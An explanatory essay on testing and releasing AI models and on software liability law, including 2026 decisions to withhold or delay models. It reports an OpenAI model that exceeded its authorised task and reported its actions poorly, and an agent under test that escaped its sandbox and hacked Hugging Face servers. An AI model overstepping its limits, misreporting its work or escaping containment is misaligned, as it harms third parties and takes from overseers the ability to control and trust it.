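A computer can run a million tests, but a person or a program has to judge the answers. At one minute per answer, a person working full time would need about eight years to judge a million answers and 2,500 years to judge 300 million. Companies let other AI models do much of the judging, although those models also make mistakes.

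Long tasks are riskier than single answers. If an AI agent goes wrong in 3 of every 10,000 actions, it has about a 26% chance of going wrong at least once in a task of 1,000 actions.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but the way people use a model can change, as it did when more people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. If 1% of conversations are of a kind the tests leave out, a model could fail in all of them, a million times a day, and still have a perfect test score.

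### What a staged release can catch

Suppose the model fails in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, and the company first uses it for 1% of its traffic for a day, which comes to a million conversations. About 300 will fail, enough to reveal the fault if anyone notices them. But if one failure in 100 leads to a complaint, the company will get only three, mixed in with that day's other complaints. If the failure is a plausible but incorrect tax figure, it may get none.

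Companies can also search for failures automatically. A monitoring program might catch half of the 300 failures and wrongly flag one in every 1,000 ordinary conversations. It would then produce 150 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms. A few people could read those 1,150 conversations in a day or two, but at full traffic they would have 115,000 to read each day. Small releases make monitoring manageable, but only for the kinds of failure the program can detect.

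A company needs the same number of failures to recognise a fault in a small release as in a full one. If it needs 30 complaints to see a pattern, and one failed conversation in 100 leads to a complaint, 3,000 conversations have to go wrong first. That takes less than two and a half hours at full traffic and ten days at 1% of traffic.

Releasing a model to a small share of traffic first limits the harm after a fault is detected. If the company needs another day to find the cause and withdraw the model, 30,000 more conversations go wrong if the model handles all traffic, but only 300 if it handles 1%.

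A staged release suits faults that are fairly common and easy to put right. If a chatbot garbles tables, for example, 3,000 people might have to ask again, and the company can fix the fault within two weeks. But if the chatbot might recommend a fatal dose of a drug, the company has to look for that fault before any release.

A trial might not reveal such a fault anyway. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations and the product handles 100 million a day, a one-day trial on 1% of traffic has only about a 10% chance of including the failure. At full traffic, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

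Testers can find rare failures sooner by asking about risky subjects more often than ordinary users do. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about drug doses, and the model gets one in 1,000 of those dangerously wrong. That makes one failure in 10 million conversations, which a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations would almost certainly miss. Testers who ask 3,000 questions about doses have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. They would need about 30 million ordinary conversations for the same chance.

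Targeted tests work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. This is the best argument for OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, but a company can still limit the damage from an unforeseen fault by releasing the product to a small number of users first.

Deliberate misuse doesn't happen at a steady rate. Once one person finds a way around a safeguard and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the same afternoon. A week without incidents among 1% of users is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard will hold. The company learns more by paying skilled people to attack the safeguard.

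### Models that companies held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations. The model could find critical security holes in operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic wanted to give the people who defend computer systems a head start. Axios points out that no regulator required this.

Mythos was dangerous to release because of something it did well, so more testing would not have made it safe. Giving defenders a head start helps only if they fix the vulnerabilities and people install the patches. Many people don't, as the WannaCry attack showed, so a few months of limited access may protect large companies much better than a dentist's office with an old computer.

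In June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, The Information reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a small group of partners would get it first, with the government "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a more general release a couple of weeks later.

This comes closer than most software releases to meeting van de Poel's condition that a democratically legitimate body should approve experiments on the public. But the officials had only made a request, and The Information described growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review new models. Companies can't easily prepare for a review without knowing what standard the reviewers will apply.

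OpenAI held back another model that autumn because of its own test results. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it reported its actions properly. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

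This time, unlike in the flattery case, OpenAI had suitable tests and acted on the results before any customer had the model. Holding the model back was probably easier because customers could keep using the previous one, which had behaved better. A startup whose only product fails a test has nothing else to sell while it fixes the problem. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

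On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several steps Anthropic had taken to slow down, and some headlines reported two of them as one.

Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models, the most capable kind, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. These classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the pause will last "until we can improve" the classifiers, so it has no fixed end. Anthropic also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

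The other was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to the essay's paragraph on this delay, reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

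The pause in releases protects people from existing models, while the pretraining delay concerns a model that nobody can use yet. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

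Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs, especially as rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating. Still, a company with large sales from its existing models can afford to wait much more easily than a startup that is running out of money.

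OpenAI and Anthropic each judged their own models by standards they had chosen. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many of their employees believe the companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Employees know more about these models than outsiders do, but the column doesn't give a number for "many".

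### Reports of shortened testing

Before these delays, in July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with months previously. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

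Testing for fewer days doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence about ordinary failures. The limit of 3 divided by the number of tests doesn't depend on how long the tests take, so a computer that runs 10,000 tests in an afternoon produces as much evidence as a team that spends six months on the same tests.

But people still need time to think of new dangers, build tests for them and interpret surprising results. The GPT-4 tester was describing this kind of work, which severe faults require most. If a company automates its old tests and releases as soon as they finish, part of the time it saves comes from not looking for new problems.

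Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and their reports concern models from 2025 or earlier. The reports can't show how long OpenAI tests its models now, or whether other companies take longer. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test can still stop a release. If companies published how long testers had each model, and whether it was the final version, outsiders could check current testing times and compare companies.

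### Proposals for outside testing and a waiting period

Amodei wants the law to require every company to do more testing. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that, under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, and to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

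He would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputes over how officials use it, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Rare failures could cause such disputes. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an official would have to decide whether a possible 30,000 failures a day is acceptable, and reasonable people could disagree.

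Amodei's other main proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He worries that AI models could otherwise improve their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

The wait applies to a company's own research, so it wouldn't stop the company from selling the model to customers, but it could give testers more time. If staff had 100,000 conversations a day with a model for 60 days and never saw a particular failure, that failure would probably occur no more than once in two million conversations. But staff aren't typical users, and even at that rate, 100 million conversations a day could produce up to 50 failures a day.

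The AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining and found, by its median estimate, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

A waiting period would have a larger effect. The project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

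Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers could keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Because they used the AI Futures Project's own model, their results are not independent confirmation.

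These estimates are very uncertain, and they measure only how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to protect its weights and improve alignment. If it does both, the delay could be worthwhile even without postponing those capabilities.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shape the rules to suit themselves. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance. He thinks the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

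He is right that fixed costs are a bigger burden for smaller companies. An outside test that costs $2 million would take 0.01% of annual sales at a company that sells $20 billion a year, but half at a startup that sells $4 million. Rules like this could therefore protect Anthropic from competitors, whatever Amodei intends.

But lawmakers could require tests only for models above a certain level of capability, and Amodei's outline is about frontier models. Most of the small custom models that concern Sacks would then be exempt. Small models can be dangerous too, though, particularly if people can download them and remove the safeguards, because nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded.

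Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay, that people had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture because it supported regulation. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation around the time of his second essay. They may all be frightened by what they are building, but they all run companies that could afford the tests.

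Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Each company would then decide for itself how much testing a release needs, and could have to pay if its product hurt somebody. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable, but in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he disagrees with people who think liability is enough by itself. The threat of having to pay may persuade a company to test for longer, but compensation makes up for a lost day's work much better than for a death.

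## Who pays in law when an unfinished product fails

Liability can make software companies test for longer only if courts enforce it, and they seldom have. In 1993 an American building contractor, M. A. Mortenson, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program malfunctioned, and Mortenson later found that its bid was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers who had run into it. But Timberline's licence limited its liability to the price of the program, and in 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced that limit.

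### Why software sellers have seldom paid

Timberline's licence was typical. Under American commercial law, most sales of goods carry an unwritten promise, called an implied warranty, that the goods are fit for ordinary use. A seller can cancel this promise with a prominent notice that the product comes "as is", and courts have generally let software companies do the same. Many licences also cap any remaining liability at the price of the program. Under such a cap, a customer who loses $5,000 of work to a $50 program can recover at most $50.

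There is a reasonable argument for capping liability. The seller of a $50 program can't tell whether a buyer will use it to plan a party or to bid for a hospital, and without a cap, the price to every buyer would have to cover possible losses on the hospital bid. The argument is much weaker for a bug the seller knows about, because the seller could warn buyers.

A customer with no claim under the contract might try tort law, which covers harm between people whether or not they have a contract. But courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in tort, meaning lost money without injury or damage to other property. One reason is that such losses can spread without limit. If a payroll program fails, a thousand employees get their wages late, and then their landlords and local shops lose money too. Another reason is that buyers and sellers can divide financial risks between them in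 a contract. For most software this reasoning is circular, because it refers the buyer back to a contract that the seller wrote and the buyer could only accept by clicking "I agree".

People injured by a defective product have a stronger claim, since in most American states they can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Software companies could reply that a program isn't a product, because the word traditionally meant a physical object. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had become severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book. The court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different, but it didn't have to decide.

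### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, ends this doubt in Europe by listing software as a product. Each member country must write it into national law. It covers products that companies first put on the market after 8 December 2026, and the previous directive, from 1985, still covers older ones. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive.

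Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a company can still be liable for a defective program if it runs the program on its own computers or gives it away. The directive's recitals, explanatory notes that guide courts but create no duties of their own, name cloud software and AI systems as products and include free software supplied in exchange for personal data. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, so the volunteers who worked on early versions of Linux would not have been liable.

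The injured person doesn't have to be a customer. If faulty driver-assistance software, such as a version of Tesla's, causes a car to hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian could claim against the manufacturer without having agreed to anything.

However, the directive covers only certain losses. The table shows how it applies to some examples. In each one, we assume that a defect caused the loss and that the victim is a private person unless described as a firm.

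| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A dosing app makes a patient ill | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A charging case catches fire and burns a sofa | Yes for the sofa, no for the case |
| A storage app erases a family's only copies of its photos | Yes |
| An accounting program erases a firm's invoices | No |
| A program wastes a week of somebody's time | No |
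| A security hole exposes private messages | No, though data protection law may help |

Most of the losses that customers complain about are therefore outside the directive. It provides no compensation for the minutes that Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants lost to crashes and freezes. It also treats work data more strictly than other property. If a freelancer keeps family photos and client invoices on one laptop, and a faulty program destroys the laptop and all its files, she can claim for the laptop and the photos but not for the invoices.

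Companies can't use a licence to exclude or cap their liability under the directive, and national laws can't cap it either. Timberline's clause would not protect it against an injured patient's claim. Mortenson would still get nothing, because it was a company and its loss was purely financial.

### Updates and proof

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The European Union removed this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls. A company is therefore liable if its own update makes a safe product dangerous, or if the product becomes dangerous because the company didn't supply a necessary update.

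The European Union's directive doesn't oblige companies to supply updates, but a company can owe compensation for neglecting them. According to its recitals, the company can't reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited a security hole. A customer who negligently ignores an update may get less compensation, or none. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a company has no reason to hold back a repair for fear of admitting fault.

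A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a program can be slow, ugly and full of bugs without being defective in this sense.

Proving a defect in somebody else's software is hard, so the directive makes it easier for claimants. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the lists of known faults from the bug deferral meetings that Kaner described. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

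If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. Someone injured by an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific and technical knowledge while the company controlled the product. This defence is directly relevant to OpenAI's argument that laboratory tests can't reveal everything. The European Union applies it using the most advanced knowledge available, so a company can't escape liability just because its own testers missed the fault. Failing to think of the right test would not have excused the flattering version of ChatGPT, for example, because one person asking the right question could expose the problem. The defence also weakens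 once users start reporting a fault, and member countries may abolish it for some products.

Nobody yet knows how courts will treat a chatbot's wrong answers. AI systems are products, but the recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. If a chatbot recommends eating a poisonous mushroom, its maker may compare the answer to a page in an encyclopedia. The victim has good grounds to reply that the software generated the answer, and that a company remains liable for a product it designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour.

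### Offering a beta under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security standards for most software and connected devices. Companies may offer unfinished software that doesn't meet these standards, but only for the limited period that testing requires. The software must carry a visible sign that it doesn't comply with the act and is available only for testing. The exception doesn't cover safety components under other EU laws.

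The act's recitals add that the company should first assess the risks, meet the security standards as far as possible, and deal with security holes as they appear. It also shouldn't force users to upgrade to a test version. This would help people like Hanselman's reader, who lost several days' work to an update he couldn't undo, but only if the company called the update a test.

Labelling software "beta" wouldn't be enough to satisfy these conditions, because the word doesn't tell people that the software doesn't comply with the act. The developer of a phone app that stayed in beta for five years, as Gmail did, would also have trouble showing that testing required all that time. Developers of many early-access games might have the same trouble, since people buy the games to play them and the money helps pay for finishing them. The act doesn't forbid charging for a test version, and it mostly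 doesn't cover ordinary websites.

Stanislavova (2026) explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any security hole that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main standards take effect on 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known exploitable holes, and must supply free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The highest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

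A company that finds such a security hole the week before launch will then have to fix it, delay the launch, or release the product openly as a test. It could still put off fixing an ordinary bug, because the act is about security.

### Two American cases against AI companies

A US case against Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, again raised the question of whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

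Character.AI had argued that it provided a service, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. Judge Conway wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. Garcia also sued Google, which replied that it was a separate company and had not created or managed the app. Conway let claims against Google proceed as well.

The ruling decided only that the Garcia case could continue, and other judges don't have to follow it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. Still, the ruling gave later claimants a way around the mushroom case, by challenging the software's design rather than its words.

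On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over harm caused in July by an AI agent that the company was still testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agent escaped from its sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security hole.

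Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or disrupts a whole community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

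A spokesperson for OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may not help much in court, because if every major lab knew about the problem, California can argue that OpenAI should have prepared for it.

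Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. Even if he wins, those profits won't necessarily go to anybody the agent harmed. But a state can bring such a case on behalf of people who never bought the product and have no contract to sue under. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### When the company has no money

A right to compensation is worth little against a company that has closed or can't pay. Humane has closed, for example, so owners of its recalled charging cases can no longer get the recall remedy.

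People with claims against a bankrupt company usually share what remains after it pays lenders who hold security over its assets. If $25 million remains and the company owes them $100 million in all, a family with a $2 million claim gets $500,000.

The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens a startup's reason to test. Suppose a startup has $2 million, and its product has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, but the startup can lose only its $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. Spending $100,000 on testing that removed the danger would be worth the money to the public but not to the startup. If the startup had to insure for the full $50 million, the insurer would charge at least $500,000 or insist on the testing.

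The EU's new directive doesn't require such insurance. If the liable company is insolvent or has closed, it lets member countries compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

### Liability compared with patching

Liability won't always make a company write safer software, even if the company can pay damages. A 2011 economic model compares liability with patches as ways to make a software monopolist improve security. In the model, the effect of liability depends heavily on how losses vary between customers. Patches can improve security and benefit society regardless of that variation, provided they are cheap for customers to install or for the company to develop.

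An example shows why the variation could matter. Suppose a program would be worth $100 to each of 1,000 customers if it were secure. If each expects to lose $10 because of security holes, nobody will pay more than $90. If the company has to cover these losses, it can charge $100 but pays out $10 per customer, so it has no more reason to fix the holes than before.

Now suppose that 900 customers expect to lose $1 each and the other 100 expect to lose $91 each. The company earns the most by charging $99 and selling only to the 900. If it halved everyone's losses, it could charge those 900 only 50 cents more each, a gain of $450. If it had to compensate everyone, it could sell to all 1,000 at $100, and halving the losses would save it $5,000. A $2,000 repair that halved the losses would therefore be worthwhile for the company only if it had to compensate customers.

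This example only works if customers know what they stand to lose. If they don't, liability may be the company's main reason to fix the holes. Liability is most useful where companies hide faults and where the harm falls heavily on a few people. Patches can't restore a lost photo, but they are better for ordinary faults that a company can repair before they do much damage.

### The objection that liability slows useful products

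A company usually earns only part of the value its product creates, but under strict liability it may have to pay for all the harm. Suppose a free health app is worth $5 a year to each of a million people and injures ten of them, at a cost of $200,000 each. The benefit is $5 million and the harm is $2 million. If the app earns $1 million from advertising, its maker will withdraw it rather than pay for the harm, and the public will be $3 million worse off.

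This has happened with physical products such as vaccines, which several American companies stopped making in the 1980s because of lawsuits. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme, now funded by a small tax on each dose. A similar fund could keep the health app on sale and still compensate the ten people, though the app's maker would have less reason to prevent the injuries.

Liability only partly favours large firms. A large firm can spread a rare claim over millions of customers, while the same claim could close a startup. But a startup with $2 million can lose only that much in an accident for which a large firm would have to pay $50 million, so it may take risks that the large firm wouldn't.

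The European Union made a small concession to startups by letting a manufacturer that uses a small software company's code agree not to reclaim compensation from that company. The victim can still sue either of them. Most companies releasing MVPs face little risk under the directive anyway, because a booking app that loses a reservation hasn't injured anybody or destroyed their property. The European Commission has to report by December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits, and on whether companies can get insurance. Until then there is no evidence of how much the directive slows companies down.

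### A labelled and an unlabelled beta

Suppose a startup offers a photo-storage app in the EU in January 2028, when both laws will apply in full, and the app erases the only copies of a family's photos.

The startup was allowed to release software that fell short of the security standards if it labelled the app as the Cyber Resilience Act requires and offered it only for a six-week test. It must still compensate the family if the app was defective. A court will consider how the startup presented the app, but under the European Union's recitals the startup can't escape liability merely by listing everything that might go wrong. The court may reduce the compensation if the startup clearly told users to keep another copy and the family negligently didn't.

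If the startup sold the same app as finished, the family has the same claim and a somewhat easier case, since it had good reason to trust the app. If the app fell short of the security standards, the startup may also be fined and have to withdraw it. If a hacker erased the photos through one of its security holes, the court would presume a defect. It is unclear whether the court would also presume one in the labelled version, because the act allows that release, but the startup admits on the label that the software doesn't comply.

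If the app merely crashes every day, neither version gives the customer a claim under the liability directive. But a separate EU law from 2019 entitles consumers to a repair, a lower price or a refund when a digital product doesn't work as they could reasonably expect. The seller can avoid this only if it told the customer about the particular shortcoming and she expressly and separately accepted it when she signed up. A "beta" logo wouldn't be enough, but a notice that the app crashes when it opens large albums, with its own box to tick, probably would be.
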